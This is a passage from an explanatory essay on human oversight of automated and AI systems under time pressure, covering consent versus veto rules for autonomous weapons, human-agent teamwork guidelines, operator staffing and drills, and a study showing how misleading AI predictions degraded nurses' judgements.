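Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues for strict limits. He wants armed forces to require human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die, and to set up independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. He fears that faster decisions will amplify errors and leave less opportunity to calm a crisis, so on this view the delay caused by a consent rule is part of its value.

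He argues that automation contributed to civilian harm or endangered civilians in seven cases. These cases support his remedy less well than he suggests. In two of them, the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, people had approved the strikes, and US military investigations put most of the blame on human error. Verification helps only if the person verifying has independent evidence and time to consider it.

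The case for letting weapons act without approval is strongest when an attack arrives faster than people can respond. Suppose ten armed drones are 20 seconds from a ship, and an operator needs four seconds to approve each shot. Under a consent rule, the crew can approve only five shots before the drones arrive, while a veto rule lets the ship's guns engage all ten. A 2023 US Defense Department directive allows for such cases. It requires extra senior review of autonomous weapons but exempts certain operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks.

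But the veto would also be hard to use. With ten objects and 20 seconds, the operator has two seconds to check each object and could miss that one is a rescue helicopter. The crew could reduce this risk by limiting the automatic mode in advance to a set area and period, and to objects that move like incoming weapons. A person would then make the main decision earlier, with more time, but that decision would stay sound only while conditions were as expected.

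Each side is persuasive about the cases it has in mind. An incoming missile resembles the mountain, since its path makes the danger clear and its speed limits the time to respond. A strike on a building because software has linked a resident to an armed group is very different, and the attacker often chooses to hurry. Mandatory approval seems right for such a strike, even if some real targets escape. Cases in between are harder, such as an unidentified aircraft that approaches a base and doesn't answer the radio.

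### Preparing for the disagreement

Much of this work can be done before anyone is under pressure. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, offer six guidelines for planning the work of people and software agents:

- **Anticipation:** forecast events, workload and shortages early enough to prepare.
- **Adaptive task allocation:** let the division of work change with urgency and workload.
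- **Prepared routines:** agree on coordinated responses, which they call "plays", and practise them.
- **Adaptable information and action:** give people only as much information as they can use at that moment.
- **Trust calibration:** build explanations and critical questions into the work.
- **Continuous monitoring:** track performance, cooperation and the condition of the people involved.

They also recommend planning when a person can intervene, particularly in decisions with high stakes or ethical weight. For the pipeline, managers could decide in advance that the software may overrule a lone faulty sensor, but that a conflict between an alarm and planned maintenance always goes to a person. The managers should also decide what happens if that person doesn't answer.

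The guidelines come from a reading of the literature and two expert workshops, one with 21 participants, and nobody has yet tested them as a set. Some may conflict when time is short. Neerincx and colleagues suggest that software prompt operators to question its output, but in a threat-detection experiment described by Matthews and colleagues, dialogue with the robot harmed the collaboration. Unless there is plenty of time, such prompts probably belong in training or in the review afterwards.

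Staffing needs a plan for the worst hour as well as the average one. Suppose requests jump from one a minute to ten, and each operator can answer two a minute. With five operators, the backlog keeps growing. With six, 29% of answers take longer than a minute, and with seven, 17% do. (This uses the same assumptions about random arrivals and answering times as before.)

Adding still more operators hardly helps, because it shortens the wait for an operator but not the time the operator needs to think. Even with no queue, about 14% of answers would take over a minute. For these slow cases, the managers need a good default, a simpler question or one answer that covers many requests. They also need to decide which requests come first. SFCTA reports that Waymo has introduced a kind of triage for operational problems since the San Francisco blackout.

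Operators should also practise disagreeing with the machine, which the Tupolev's crew had never done with TCAS. Pipeline managers could run drills in which sometimes the software is wrong, sometimes the operator's instruments are wrong, and sometimes the connection drops. Operators will learn to approve quickly if every alarm in the drills is correct, and to refuse if most are false.

### Testing people and machines together

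A machine that performs well alone can still make its users perform worse. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ones to the others.

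The participants worked with four set-ups: no AI, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or both. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

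A result can be more than 100% worse because the researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. If the average rating without AI is 7 for emergencies and 5 for other cases, the gap is 2 points. A result that is 100% worse reduces the gap to zero, and one that is 120% worse reduces it to −0.4, which means participants worry slightly more about the patients who are safe.

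An average could hide this. If predictions improved performance by 60% in nine cases out of ten and worsened it by 110% in the tenth, the average gain would still be 43%. A hospital that saw only that figure might buy the system without learning that nurses could no longer recognise an emergency in the tenth case.

Misleading predictions harmed participants' judgements even on cases they handled easily without AI. The researchers attribute this to participants not reliably recognising when the AI was wrong, rather than to laziness. The experiment included only a dozen licensed nurses, so it provides much weaker evidence about experienced staff than about students. The largest losses also come from the most misleading predictions, so they don't show how often a real system would do such harm. The article reports the quality of judgements, but not whether they came in time.

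The researchers recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, badly and somewhere in between, and reporting the results for each kind separately. They advise against relying on patches for the faults a test reveals, because no test finds every fault. They are developing tools for this kind of testing, so they have an interest in its adoption, but they admit that it is slower and more expensive than testing the AI alone. They also criticise Article 14 for not examining how AI shapes human decisions. That is a little harsh, since the article mentions the tendency to over-rely on a system, though it doesn't itself prescribe a joint test.

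When decisions have a deadline, a joint test should also measure time. Testers could record when each side first reported, when the reports first conflicted, and when one decision took effect. The time between the last two is how long the conflict took to settle. Testers should also count decisions that missed the deadline, vetoes that came too late, and actions that one side reversed.

The testers need to include proposals they know to be wrong and count how many the operators stop in time. A test of speed alone would favor operators who always give in, because they settle every conflict immediately. If operators stop 95 of 100 wrong proposals when they have 30 seconds, but only 20 when they have five seconds, a five-second veto gives them very little control.
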